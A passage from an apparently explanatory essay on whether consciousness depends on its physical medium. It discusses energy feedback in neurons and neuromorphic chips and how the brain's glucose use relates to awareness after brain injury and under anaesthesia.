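Defenders of medium independence reply that efficiency is a property of a particular machine, not of the computation it performs. Chirimuuta reports that the philosopher Zoe Drayson accepts that the properties of neural tissue affect how the brain processes information. But for Drayson, computing means implementing a formal system, a set of abstract rules for manipulating symbols, and these rules do not specify any material.

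Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini defend a similar position in a reply to Chirimuuta on The Brains Blog. They argue that every implementation depends on its medium, because the medium determines how much energy each operation takes and how much heat it produces, but that this does not rule out implementing the same computation in another medium. They add that physical properties that carry no information may still be useful, because they may support the ones that do. They point out that neuromorphic engineers already try to implement the brain's computations in other materials, and have made machines that recognise images much more efficiently than conventional processors.

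This is a good answer to Thagard's conclusion that substrate independence is false, but it doesn't refute Chirimuuta's practical claim. She can grant that the brain's computations are medium-independent by definition and still doubt that silicon could run them on a practical amount of energy.

Chirimuuta also questions whether the brain implements a formal system at all. Williams, in *Two senses of medium independence*, distinguishes two things philosophers mean by an "abstract" description. It may describe a mathematical object, such as Turing's ideal machine, or a physical thing with some details left out, as a metro map does. Chirimuuta says that models of the brain are abstract in the second way. A metro map can be useful even if nobody built the tunnels to match it, and a successful computer model of vision likewise does not prove that the brain runs the model's program.

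*The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* proposes that some neurotransmitters are themselves part of what the brain computes with. If so, either some of the brain's cognitive operations are not computations, existing mathematical theories of computation do not fit the brain, or some computation depends on its medium. The proposal still needs evidence that the chemical's identity matters, and not just its effect on the receiving cell, because another substance with the same effect could carry the same message.

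### How costly is impossible?

The resource argument is a reason to expect that copying the brain in another material would take more energy, but it includes no estimate of how much more. Chirimuuta acknowledges that no one has yet estimated how much computing it would take to simulate the brain's chemistry as well as its electrical signals.

The energy needed to simulate the brain's chemistry could change the conclusion. If adding the chemistry multiplied Thagard's half a gigawatt by a thousand, one simulated brain would need 500 gigawatts, roughly a seventh of the world's electricity. Hardware a thousand times as efficient would bring that back to the output of one power station. If the chemistry multiplied the energy by a million, the simulation would need about 25 times as much power as humanity now uses for all purposes, and the same improvement in hardware would still leave it needing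 500 gigawatts.

Chirimuuta excludes speculative technology from her definition of "feasible", which is sensible for judging what engineers can do soon. But under this definition, a system could become practically medium-independent because hardware improved, even if the system itself had not changed. Whether a mind could exist in silicon presumably does not depend on the current state of hardware or the price of electricity.

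### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, treats dependence on material as a choice that engineers could make to save energy. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he describes ordinary digital models as immortal, because people can run the same model on another machine if the first one breaks. Running the same model on different machines requires precisely made hardware and a lot of energy. Engineers could instead use very low-power analogue circuits and let a learning procedure exploit the quirks of each one. The learned values would then work properly only in that piece of hardware and would be lost with it, so Hinton calls this mortal computation.

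A value learned on one chip can give the wrong result on another. Suppose a circuit is meant to double its input, which it multiplies by a learned value w and a fixed factor g. Small manufacturing differences make g vary from chip to chip. On a chip where g is 0.8, training arrives at w = 2.5, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. If that value is copied to a chip where g is 1.25, the circuit multiplies its input by 3.125 instead of 2. The second chip needs w = 1.6. Training can find the right value on each chip without anyone measuring g, as long as the learning procedure uses the chip's actual output.

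Someone who measured both factors could convert one value into the other. That would be much harder with billions of irregular components, but a commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Hinton's proposal expects that scanning a chip would allow more precise copying than Hinton suggests. Hinton's method is to train a new machine to imitate the old one's outputs, so a skill can move to new hardware even when the learned values cannot, though the copy may differ in situations the training did not cover.

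Hinton suspects that large digital systems are better at acquiring knowledge than brains are, despite using more energy, and he does not conclude that minds need mortal hardware. In the summary of his lecture, CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he calls teaching by imitation slow and painful. Copies of a digital model can instead learn from different data and combine what they have learned by averaging the changes to their connection strengths. Digital models can also use backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which scales better than any known method for analogue hardware.

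Being "mortal" in this sense is also a weaker condition than being precarious in metabolic views. A mortal computer loses its knowledge if its hardware breaks, but it does not have to keep working to keep that hardware intact. If its memory holds the learned values without power, it could be switched off for a year and lose nothing. Some researchers propose mortal computers that would also maintain themselves, which goes well beyond Hinton's proposal to give up copyability to use less power.

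### Biological computationalism

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, connect energy to consciousness more directly. They accept that brains compute, but say that brains do so in a different way from digital computers, and that consciousness may require this biological kind of computation. They propose three conditions:

- **Hybrid computation:** discrete events such as spikes interact with continuous changes such as voltages and electric fields.
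- **Scale integration:** processes in molecules, cells and whole brain regions depend on one another, so no single level works like a self-contained program.
- **Dynamico-structural co-determination:** the brain's activity changes its physical structure, which in turn shapes its activity.

The need to save energy explains why the brain would have these features. A computer keeps its software separate from the details of its transistors. Milinkovic and Aru argue that this separation would take too much energy in a brain, which instead reuses the same processes at several levels. For example, some neurons save energy by sending graded voltages instead of spikes. Graded voltages can also carry more information per second.

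Milinkovic describes energy limits as "constitutive" of neural computation, meaning they are part of what makes it the kind of computation it is. His examples support the weaker claim that energy limits led brains to compute this way. None of the three conditions limits energy use, so an engineer might build a machine that meets them all for other reasons and give it unlimited power. Ali's networks similarly kept their predictive code once the energy target was gone. Milinkovic and Aru call the conditions "at best necessary" and leave open whether neuromorphic, fluid or field-based hardware could meet them.

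There is some evidence that scale integration is related to consciousness. In recordings that Milinkovic and colleagues analysed, it was higher in people who were awake than in people in deep sleep or under propofol or xenon anaesthesia. But it was also lower in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams. If scale integration tracked consciousness itself, it should be closer to its waking level in REM sleep. The measure may partly track alertness or contact with the outside world.

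Critics have questioned both the contrast with digital computers and the role of energy. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) points out that running software also puts hardware into a particular physical state, so the two are less separate than people usually say. It also argues that a digital copy of a continuous process can be good enough if its rounding errors are smaller than the brain's own random variation. For example, if a neuron's voltage varies randomly by about 1 millivolt, rounding it to the nearest tenth of a millivolt increases the total variation by only about 0.04 per cent. Milinkovic answers that a digital system only approximates the continuity that a brain has. That is true, but he would still have to explain why a difference too small to affect what the brain does matters to experience.

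The NESS's *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025) agrees that brains are hybrid and that their hardware and software are inseparable, but suggests that the brain's energy limits may be incidental to consciousness. An AI might face different physical limits or practically none, and it is unclear why that would prevent it from being conscious. This objection seems right if energy explains only how the brain became organised as it is.

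### From feasibility to consciousness

If Chirimuuta is right that reproducing all the brain's abilities in silicon would take more resources than anyone could supply, then machines with human-like consciousness are very unlikely. That would matter a great deal in practice, but it would not show that a machine with all those abilities would lack consciousness if someone did build it. A functionalist could accept every step of the resource argument and still expect the machine to be conscious.

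In *Evidencing Biological Naturalism* (2026), Chirimuuta argues for the stronger conclusion that the medium independence required by computational functionalism cannot hold in conscious beings, because what a process does is too closely tied to the material doing it. She thinks the greater energy efficiency of medium-dependent processing is already enough to rule out medium independence. Efficiency gives some reason to expect that evolution tied signalling to the chemistry of living cells, which would support the claim that what neurons signal depends on what they do to stay alive. But it cannot establish that experience requires this connection, because the most efficient way to achieve something may not be the only way.

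Practical dependence on a material is also not unique to living things. Chirimuuta expects quantum computers to have it, because no conventional machine could match their speed. She suggests that current deep learning systems arguably have it too, since they can feasibly run only on specialised chips. Neither kind of machine is alive, so even if the brain depends on its material in this sense, it would not follow that the brain is conscious because it is alive.

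Thagard is more tentative about consciousness. He lists several brain mechanisms that might produce it, such as broadcasting information across the brain, and suggests that because they use a lot of energy, they might depend on the particular kind that brains use. But a process that needs a lot of energy does not necessarily need a particular kind. Steelmaking, for example, takes a lot of energy, but a furnace can run on gas or electricity.

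Rejecting these arguments would not show that neuromorphic chips are conscious. Anderson and Piccinini defend the medium independence of computation, but they also argue that consciousness has aspects that are not computational. On their view, a chip could carry out the brain's computations exactly and still lack those aspects. *Can artificial systems become conscious* accepts that a simulated metabolism is physically different from a real one and that the difference might matter, but holds that this difference alone does not show that consciousness requires biology.

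The resource argument also leaves out the property central to most metabolic views. Chirimuuta defines what the brain does by its cognitive functions alone, setting aside tasks such as maintaining the cell membrane. She later cites Godfrey-Smith to argue that no sharp line separates the two, but her test is still whether another material could match the brain's cognitive abilities with a reasonable amount of resources. A future chip might do so on 20 watts, with durable parts that it never repairs. It would be a counterexample to her prediction, but Seth and Jonas would have the same reason as before to deny that it was conscious. They also wouldn't count a hummingbird's high energy use against it, since the bird still maintains itself.

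## How a shortage of energy changes what neurons and chips do

When food is scarce, a hummingbird can let its body temperature fall overnight and use far less energy until morning. Its reserves affect what it does, and what it does affects its reserves. Energy feedback is the same relation inside a signalling system. If x stands for the system's input, a for its activity and ε for its energy reserve, two statements describe it:

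a = f(x, ε)

rate of change of ε = supply − use(a)

The second statement is true of anything that runs on a limited store, such as a torch. The first is more demanding because it requires the same input to produce different activity when the reserve is different. An experimenter can test this by holding the input x steady, changing the reserve ε and recording the signals. Spiking chips with a steady supply fail this test, as their power equation showed.

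The feedback can also work in either direction, and neurons show both. A low energy reserve can reduce activity, which tends to let the reserve recover, or increase activity, which depletes the reserve further.

### From a spike to a fuel shortage and back

A burst of spikes lets sodium into a neuron, and the sodium–potassium pump removes it by splitting ATP into a spent form called ADP. The ratio of ATP to ADP drops just beneath the membrane. Neurons have potassium channels, called K-ATP channels, that ATP keeps shut and ADP helps to open. When the drop in the ratio opens them, potassium leaves the cell, the voltage moves away from the firing threshold, and the same input causes fewer spikes. Fewer spikes let in less sodium, so the pump needs less ATP and the ratio recovers. *Loss of SUR1 and Kir6.2 ATP-sensitive potassium channel subunits* describes the channels as gatekeepers that help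 prevent metabolic overload.

These channels are common in the cortex. In *Lactate is an energy substrate for rodent cortical neurons*, Karagiannis, Gallopin and colleagues (2021) treated 63 neurons in slices of rat cortex with drugs that open or block the channels, and every neuron responded. In a smaller set of neurons, blocking the channels raised the resting voltage by 2.6 millivolts on average, so some must already have been open. They then filled mouse neurons with a solution that contained no ATP and extra sodium. In 19 of 26 normal cells, this produced the kind of outward current that quietens a neuron. Cells from mice that lacked the gene for the channel's pore did not produce it.

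In the same experiments on brain slices, neurons fired more when the researchers gave them extra lactate, a fuel that the brain's supporting cells may pass to neurons. This effect depended on the K-ATP channels. Extra glucose did not increase firing.

A slower response to an energy shortage involves adenosine. When ADP builds up, one enzyme converts two ADP molecules into one ATP and one AMP, and another breaks the AMP down into adenosine. The adenosine leaves the cell and reduces the release of glutamate, the main transmitter that excites neurons, at nearby synapses. The neuron that used the ATP and its neighbours may therefore receive less input.

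Sims and Dale (2014), in *Activity-Dependent Adenosine Release May Be Linked to Activation of Na+-K+ ATPase*, looked for a link between the sodium-potassium pump and adenosine in slices of rat brain. After they stimulated the tissue, sodium began to rise inside the cells, and adenosine followed about 90 seconds later. Either the sodium itself or the pump's use of ATP could have caused the release. To find out which, they removed calcium from the fluid, which prevented widespread network activity, and blocked the pump with a drug. Sodium inside the cells rose further, but adenosine outside them fell, which suggests that the pump's use of ATP caused the release. The adenosine signal isn't specific to one neuron's reserves, however, because supporting cells also release ATP that enzymes outside the cell convert into adenosine (*Energy Homeostasis Disruption in Neurological Disorders*).

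A severe shortage can instead make a neuron more excitable. Without enough ATP, the sodium-potassium pump slows, sodium accumulates, and the resting voltage rises towards the threshold, so the neuron fires more easily. If this continues, the voltage stays so high that the sodium channels cannot reopen and the neuron stops firing, a condition called depolarisation block. Fardet and Levina (2020) point out in *Simple models including energy and spike constraints reproduce complex activity patterns* that whether a neuron short of energy becomes quieter or more excitable depends on the balance between the channels and the pump.

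### How far ATP falls in a healthy brain

These mechanisms matter only if a neuron's ATP concentration changes, and *Perfect energy stability in neurons* (Barros and Baeza-Lehnert, 2019) reports that it hardly does. Stimulation tripled the neurons' use of ATP, but the concentration stayed the same because production rose to match use from second to second. Barros and Baeza-Lehnert suspect that real depletion may be a sign of disease.

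*Intracellular ATP levels in mouse cortical excitatory neurons varies with sleep–wake states* found that ATP does change between sleep and waking, and took this as strong support for the idea that ATP controls firing through K-ATP channels. The two findings may be compatible, since ATP production could keep up with a few seconds of stimulation even if ATP levels drift over longer periods. ATP just under the membrane could also fall without much change in the cell as a whole. But a change in ATP during sleep does not show that ATP caused the change in firing, because sleep could affect both.

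*The Energy Homeostasis Principle* proposes that neurons respond to a fall in ATP by producing more of it and using less. Producing more ATP does not change a neuron's signals, so the fall should affect signalling most when production cannot keep up with use.

### Mice on short rations

The 29 per cent saving mentioned earlier, in the visual cortex of food-restricted mice, comes from *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, by Zahid Padamsey and colleagues. They fed adult male mice less until the animals fell to 85 per cent of their starting weight, which took two to three weeks. The mice ate until full before each recording, so the results reflect long-term scarcity rather than momentary hunger.

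The researchers measured the currents that incoming signals caused in individual neurons while the awake mice watched a film of natural scenes. The currents were smaller in food-restricted mice than in well-fed mice, and the researchers calculated that reversing them took less ATP. To check this, they blocked ATP production and found that the remaining ATP ran down more slowly in the food-restricted mice. The neurons still fired as often as before because two other changes made up for the weaker currents. The membrane's resistance rose by 22 per cent, so a given current changed the voltage more, and the resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold.

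These changes made the neurons less precise. Higher resistance also magnifies random currents, which set off spikes more easily when the threshold is nearer. Neurons in this part of the brain usually respond best to edges at a particular angle, and in the food-restricted mice the range of angles that made them fire was 32 per cent wider. A computer program could still use the neurons' activity to tell an outdoor scene from the inside of the home cage, but it was worse at telling apart similar scenes from one place. The food-restricted mice were as good as the other mice at distinguishing patterns that differed by 10 degrees, but worse at 7.5 degrees.

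The cause seems to have been a drop in leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the body's fat. The food-restricted mice had less of it even after a full meal, and ten days of extra leptin restored their neurons' precision to normal. This energy feedback depends on the body's fat reserve, which leptin signals to the brain. An experimenter can therefore change the signal without changing the reserve.

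The response may differ between male and female mice. The same group's follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, notes that males and females save energy differently in muscle, bone and fat.

### Firing to burn off a surplus

Too much ATP may also make neurons spike without any obvious input, as Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) propose in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*. Such spikes are puzzling if neurons fire only to pass on information, since staying silent would save energy.

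Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that make most of its ATP, pass electrons along a chain of proteins and use the energy to pump protons across a membrane. The protons flow back through an enzyme that turns ADP into ATP. An idle neuron uses little ATP, so little ADP returns to the enzyme. The proton flow nearly stops, electrons back up along the chain, and some escape and form reactive oxygen species, which damage cells in high doses. A spike would relieve this backup by turning ATP back into ADP. Very heavy use of ATP also lets electrons escape, so damage should be lowest at an intermediate rate of use.

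In one of their models, a neuron responds to the quantity

M = R × (A − A*)

where R is the level of reactive oxygen species, A is the level of ATP and A* is the level at which R is lowest. When M is high, the neuron has a harmful surplus and fires without input. When M is strongly negative, it is short of ATP and does not fire even if other neurons excite it.

They also built a network of 10,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, each with a current that depends on its metabolic state. When they switched off the network's outside input, the activity died away, ATP accumulated, and the surplus made a few neurons fire. These set off others, and the whole network became active again.

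No one has yet shown that this happens in a brain. Heart mitochondria produce more reactive oxygen species when demand is low, but Chintaluri and Vogels acknowledge that no one has observed this in neurons. The best evidence is that the fruit fly neurons that control sleep fire faster when reactive oxygen species build up. The theory also requires that the extra firing lower the level of reactive oxygen species. It predicts, for example, that silencing Purkinje cells, large neurons of the cerebellum that fire spontaneously, would raise their ATP and reactive oxygen species and kill them sooner.

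### A spiking model with an energy variable

Most models of spiking neurons leave energy out, as *Unveiling the role of local metabolic constraints* notes. An exception is a network by Burroni, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, whose neurons draw on local pools of energy. Fardet and Levina's simpler model adds a reserve, ε, to the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron found in many chips. Between spikes, it follows three equations:

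C × (rate of change of V) = g(L − V) + I

L = L₀ + (L₁ − L₀)(1 − ε/ε₀)

τ × (rate of change of ε) = [1 − ε/(αε₀)]³ − (V − F)/(D − F)

The first equation describes the ordinary neuron with a capacitor C, a leak g and an input current I, except that the voltage now leaks towards a resting value L instead of zero. In the second equation, L depends on the energy reserve. L equals L₀ when the reserve is at its normal level ε₀, and L₁ when the reserve is empty.

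The third equation describes how the reserve changes, at a speed set by τ. Its first term refills the reserve when ε is below αε₀, where α measures the cell's energetic health and is 1 in a healthy cell. The second term is the energy the pumps use, which grows with the voltage V. If V stays at F, the reserve settles at αε₀. If V stays at D, the reserve runs down to zero and the model neuron dies.

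The neuron fires only if V reaches the threshold and the energy reserve, ε, is above a minimum. Each spike resets V and subtracts a fixed amount, δ, from ε.

Suppose L₀ is −70 millivolts, L₁ is −50 and the threshold is −55. With a full reserve, the neuron needs an input that raises its voltage by 15 millivolts to fire. At half the reserve, L is −60 and 5 millivolts are enough. At a quarter, L reaches −55 and the neuron fires with no input, until the reserve falls below the minimum and the neuron stops firing.

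When Fardet and Levina gradually lowered α, the model neuron's resting voltage rose, background noise began to trigger uncontrolled firing, and finally the neuron stopped responding. Real neurons can go through similar stages when they run short of oxygen. In a network of 1,000 model neurons, adjusting the connections and thresholds could hide the damage by keeping background firing almost the same as α fell. But when the researchers tripled the input, neurons that had fired continuously now fired in separate bursts.

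A second version adds K-ATP channels and a current that slows repeated firing. It matched recordings from neurons that fire after inhibition ends or quickly go into depolarisation block, including some behaviour that the same model could not reproduce without energy. These fits show that an energy variable is useful, but not that the equations describe real metabolism. The researchers chose the cubic term because it was the simplest form that gave the behaviour they wanted, and ε does not correspond to any measurable quantity in a cell.

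If L₁ equals L₀ and δ is zero, the model behaves like an ordinary leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose firing does not depend on its energy reserve.

### How a chip's supply stays constant

A chip with a steady supply behaves like that special case because of its voltage regulator. A reference circuit in the regulator produces a voltage that barely changes with temperature or battery charge. An amplifier compares the regulator's output with this reference and adjusts a transistor to correct any difference. A typical lithium battery supplies about 4.2 volts when full and 3 volts when nearly empty, but a 1.8-volt regulator has the same output in both cases. The integrate-and-fire circuit therefore reaches its threshold in the same way whether the battery is full or nearly empty.

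Eventually the battery voltage drops too low for the regulator to hold its output. Transistors then switch more slowly, and a digital circuit may read a bit before it has settled. Many chips prevent such errors with a brownout detector, which holds the processor in reset while the supply voltage is below a minimum. The energy reserve therefore doesn't affect activity until the cut-off, when activity stops. This cut-off meets the definition of energy feedback because stopping also saves the remaining energy, but it is much cruder than a neuron's gradual response.

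Without a regulator, some circuits would respond more gradually as the supply voltage falls. In a clockless chip, each block waits for the one before it, so a lower voltage can slow the computation without making it wrong, and slower work draws less power. Analogue neurons of the kind Carver Mead proposed are far more sensitive because they run transistors below their switching voltage, where the current depends exponentially on the control voltage. At room temperature, a change of about 25 millivolts can double the current. If a falling supply shifted the control voltages by that much, a circuit could leak charge twice as fast and need more input to fire. Designers of analogue chips therefore take particular care to keep these voltages steady.

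### A network that runs straight from a solar cell

*Powering AI at the edge* (Jebali, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip designed to run on harvested light. The researchers connected its supply pins directly to a solar cell 5 millimetres square, with no regulator in between. The chip stores its neural network in 32,768 memristors, components whose resistance serves as memory and stays the same when the power goes off. The network doesn't use spikes, and its weights and neuron outputs can each be only +1 or −1.

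Many memristor chips do their arithmetic with analogue currents, which saves energy but needs a precise power supply. Jebali and colleagues instead stored each weight in a pair of memristors, one with high resistance and one with low. The chip reads a weight by checking which memristor has the lower resistance. A dip in the power supply affects both memristors equally, so the comparison usually still gives the right answer.

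When the supply voltage falls, the chip begins to misread weights stored as pairs of resistances that are too similar. A few misread weights rarely matter, because each neuron counts how many of its inputs match their weights and compares the count with a threshold. If the count is 20 above the threshold, two or three mistakes don't change the output, but if it is one above, a single mistake can. With a laboratory supply of 1.2 volts, output errors appeared only when the count was within one of the threshold. At 0.9 volts, they appeared when the count was as far as five from it.

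The researchers measured how often such errors occurred under different amounts of light, then put those rates into simulations of two larger networks. One recognised handwritten digits and the other sorted small photographs into ten categories:

| Light (1 = full sunlight) | Handwritten digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No hardware errors | 97.2% | 86.6% |
| 8 | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| 0.8 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
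| 0.36 | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| 0.08 | 96.5% | 73.4% |

Most of the digits that the network misclassified only in dim light were unusual examples that were hard to classify anyway. The food-restricted mice also lost fine distinctions before coarse ones, but for a different reason. Their neurons saved energy by using weaker currents, then compensated for the lost signal.

### Whether a fault can be feedback

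A cell's energy supply can affect its signals without the effect being useful. For example, a neuron whose pumps are failing fires uncontrollably, which doesn't benefit the organism. So the solar-powered chip's malfunction in dim light can't be discounted just because it isn't useful, as the mouse's adaptation is.

A better test is whether the change in signalling affects the energy reserve, and the chip mostly fails it. A wrong output uses about as much energy as a right one, and neither affects the light reaching the solar cell. The chip uses about two thirds less energy at 0.7 volts than at 1.2, but the saving would be the same if every output were correct. The solar cell also stores no energy, so the chip has a varying supply but no real reserve.

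Adding a capacitor between the solar cell and the chip would create energy feedback, because the capacitor's voltage would depend on how much energy it held and would affect both the chip's errors and its energy use. This would be feedback even though the chip's designers would see the errors only as a nuisance. K-ATP channels tend to protect a neuron's energy reserve by changing its signals, but the modified chip would have no such response.

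### Adding the missing variable

Programming a chip with Fardet and Levina's equations would not by itself give it energy feedback, because the variable ε would just be a number in memory. The model neurons would go silent if someone set ε to zero while the battery was full, and they would keep firing on a nearly empty battery if ε stayed high. The energy levels of Boden's simulated animals were likewise not tied to a real energy supply.

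If the program instead sets ε from a measurement of the battery, the chip's own reserve affects when its neurons fire, and their firing affects the reserve. This link is arguably artificial, since a programmer could delete it and leave the rest of the chip working, whereas a neuron cannot do without its sodium–potassium pump. Leptin is a closer comparison, because it also signals the level of a reserve elsewhere in the body, and an experimenter can replace it with an injection.

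Chips could be designed to respond to an energy shortage more like neurons do. Each circuit could have its own small capacitor, which would refill slowly and supply the charge for its spikes. If the capacitor received one billionth of an ampere and each spike used one trillionth of a coulomb, the circuit could sustain at most 1,000 spikes a second. Each circuit would then respond to its own shortage instead of a battery reading shared by all of them.

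Either design would make chips match neurons in this one property, but it would not satisfy the metabolic views described earlier, because every one of them that requires energy feedback also requires self-maintenance.

### Whether neurons work for their food

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for most of his career that minds are a kind of computation. Late in life, influenced partly by Terrence Deacon's book *Incomplete Nature*, he came to think that how computers get their energy might matter. In a talk, he compared a chip to a communist economy, in which the power supply provides for every transistor no matter how useful it has been, and the brain to a capitalist one, in which neurons have to compete to earn their energy. He suggested that this competition might be essential for intelligence.

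A program can simulate competition. Genetic algorithms have done so for decades by copying the candidate solutions that score well and deleting the rest. A program could also give credits to the units of a network that reduced its errors and silence those that ran out. If competition helps a system learn by changing which units have influence, credits can do that as well as energy can. Simulated competition therefore seems a good reply to a claim about intelligence, but it is a weaker reply to a metabolic view, because the power supply still maintains the memory that holds a simulated unit after its credits run out.

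Dennett's comparison also requires neurons to compete for fuel, and the evidence for that is weak. Young neurons compete for the growth factors they need to survive, but these are chemical signals, not fuel. In mature neurons, Barros and Baeza-Lehnert found that ATP production followed demand almost immediately, which looks more like energy supplied as needed than energy given in return for useful work. Chintaluri and Vogels argue that neurons control their glucose intake less tightly than many other cells do and keep no long-term reserves, so an idle neuron keeps receiving fuel it has little use for. If they are right, surplus energy endangers an idle neuron, which fires to use it up.

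## What happens to awareness when the brain's energy use falls

Neurons use fuel almost as fast as they receive it, so a person whose heart stops loses consciousness within about ten seconds. Researchers timed this in the 1940s by cutting off the blood supply to volunteers' heads with an inflatable cuff around the neck. After a cardiac arrest, electrodes on the scalp usually stop detecting electrical activity in the brain within half a minute.

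Severe low blood sugar acts more slowly, because the blood still carries oxygen and some glucose. A person usually becomes confused over several minutes and may then fall into a coma. But awareness does not depend on glucose in particular. After several weeks of fasting, the brain gets more than half its energy from ketones, which the liver makes from fat. People in that state have stayed alert at glucose levels that would normally cause a coma.

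Awareness clearly needs energy, but energy use could relate to it in three ways. It could enable awareness, indicate the neural activity that produces awareness, or be part of the experience itself. A battery-powered radio illustrates the differences. The battery enables the sound, because the radio is silent without it. The current rises with the volume, so a meter on the battery indicates how loudly the radio is playing. The sound itself consists of vibrations in the air, and neither the battery nor the current is part of it.

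A conference abstract in *toward science of consciousness day 2* (2010) takes the enabling view of the brain's high energy use, borrowing the term "enabling" from the neuroscientist Christof Koch. *Consciousness as a Physical Process Caused by the Organization of Energy* is closer to the third view, since it attributes consciousness to the way energy is organised in the brain. Only the third view would give a reason to doubt that a chip could be conscious if it did everything a brain does except metabolise. The other two imply only that a conscious machine would need power, as any machine does.

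### A threshold after brain injury

Stender, Mortensen and colleagues (2016), in *The Minimal Energetic Requirement of Sustained Awareness after Brain Injury*, looked for the lowest brain energy use at which people show awareness. They studied 131 patients. Some had unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly called the vegetative state, in which people open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Others were in a minimally conscious state, in which people show limited signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. A third group had recovered beyond that state.

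The researchers injected a radioactive form of glucose that active cells take up and trap, then measured it with a PET scanner. They compared the signal from the cortex with that from tissue outside the brain, which the injury had not affected. They used the healthier half of each brain, because people can be conscious with only one working hemisphere.

| Group | People | Average glucose use (healthy = 100%) | People above the threshold |
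|---|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive | 49 | 38% | 11 |
| Minimally conscious | 65 | 56% | 62 |
| Recovered beyond that state | 17 | 63% | 17 |
| Healthy | 28 | 100% | 28 |

The threshold that best separated unresponsive from minimally conscious patients was about 42 per cent of normal, and it classified 88 per cent of them correctly. The researchers had chosen it using 35 patients, and it worked almost as well on the other 79.

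Some of the apparent errors turned out to be early signs of recovery. Of the 11 unresponsive patients above the threshold, eight had regained consciousness a year later and the other three had died. Of the 38 below it, one recovered according to the paper's text and two according to its table of outcomes. In *Global glucose metabolism rate as diagnostic marker for disorder of consciousness*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on 46 patients in Beijing and found that a threshold of 41 per cent classified 85 per cent of them correctly.

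These results are impressive for a diagnostic test, but weaker evidence that awareness switches on at a particular level of energy use. The statistical method always finds a best dividing line between two groups, even if nothing changes abruptly there. It would also find the height that best separates men from women. Three minimally conscious patients were below the line too, so either the measurements were slightly off or 42 per cent is not a strict minimum.

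The patients' diagnoses were also based on their behaviour. *PET in conjunction with resting-state functional MRI*, a study of 84 patients with long-term disorders of consciousness, identified eight with signs of brain processing that their behaviour did not reveal. If some unresponsive patients are aware but cannot show it, the threshold may partly separate people who can respond from people who can't.

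Stender and colleagues argue that the brain must use enough energy for a patient to regain awareness, but that this alone is not sufficient. Comatose patients support the second claim. According to *Mindsight*, the brain's energy use in acute coma is about 50 to 70 per cent of normal, which is above the threshold.

### What anaesthetics do to the brain's energy use

Anaesthesia lets researchers study people with healthy brains. Shulman, Hyder and Rothman (2009), in *Brain Energy Supports the State of Consciousness*, reviewed PET studies in which the brain's energy use fell by about 45 per cent when anaesthesia made people unresponsive. They proposed that high energy use is a necessary property of the conscious state, which they defined as the ability to respond to stimuli.

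Their own measurements suggest why energy use falls. In rats, they compared how fast neurons burned glucose, G, with how fast the brain released and recycled the transmitter glutamate, V. Across states from deep anaesthesia to lighter ones, the results fitted a straight line:

G = V + 0.10

Neurons in an awake rat used about 0.8 micromoles of glucose per gram of brain per minute. They still used 0.10 when signalling stopped, so most of the energy went on signalling. If glucose use (G) fell by 45 per cent, from 0.80 to 0.44, the signalling rate (V), measured in the same units, would fall by about half, from 0.70 to 0.34. An anaesthetic that quietens neurons would therefore lower the brain's energy use even if the brain had plenty of fuel.

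The anaesthetised brain does seem to still have fuel available. Shulman, Rothman and Hyder (1999), in *Stimulated changes in localized cerebral energy consumption under anesthesia*, compared glucose use in the sensory areas of awake and anaesthetised animals. Glucose use started lower in the anaesthetised animals, but stimulation raised it to similar levels in both groups. Raising one region's energy use to its waking level evidently did not wake the animal.

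The size of the fall varies greatly between drugs. *Comparative effects of dexmedetomidine, propofol, sevoflurane, and S-ketamine* describes a trial in which 160 healthy men received a placebo or one of four anaesthetics, at doses meant to make half of them unresponsive. Kantonen, Laaksonen and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, analysed scans and interviews from the trial. The table combines figures from *Comparative effects of dexmedetomidine, propofol, sevoflurane, and S-ketamine* (2018) with the interviews:

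| Drug | Whole-brain glucose use (placebo = 100%) | Unresponsive when the scan tracer went in | Unresponsive people who later reported experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexmedetomidine | 63% | 55% | 15 of 18 |
| Propofol | 71% | 45% | 4 of 11 |
| Sevoflurane | 71% | 85% | 5 of 11 |
| S-ketamine | 96% | 45% | Too drowsy or confused to interview |

These people became unresponsive while their brains' energy use was still well above the threshold for injured patients. The averages include men who could still respond, but excluding them would change the sevoflurane figure little. Even if the responsive 15 per cent had used as much glucose as the placebo group, the others would have averaged (71 − 15) ÷ 0.85, or about 66 per cent of the placebo level. Higher doses lower energy use further. *Metabolic Profiles of Propofol and Fospropofol* cites a study in which propofol reduced it by 48 to 58 per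 cent in people who had become unresponsive.

People given S-ketamine, a form of ketamine, can stop responding without any large fall in the brain's energy use. Långsjö, Maksimow and colleagues (2005), in *S-ketamine anesthesia increases cerebral blood flow in excess of the metabolic needs*, gave eight volunteers a full anaesthetic dose. Blood flow to the brain rose by 36 per cent, but the brain as a whole used no less oxygen or glucose. People often describe vivid, dreamlike experiences after ketamine, so the drug may cut them off from their surroundings without ending experience. If so, the study is clearer evidence that people can stop responding without a fall in energy use than that they can lose awareness without one.

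Dexmedetomidine is a better counterexample to a simple link between energy use and awareness. It lowered the brain's energy use more than any other drug in the trial, yet people given it were the most likely to report experiences afterwards, mostly dreamlike ones. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could interview only 11 of the 30 people made unresponsive by sevoflurane, and people forget dreams.

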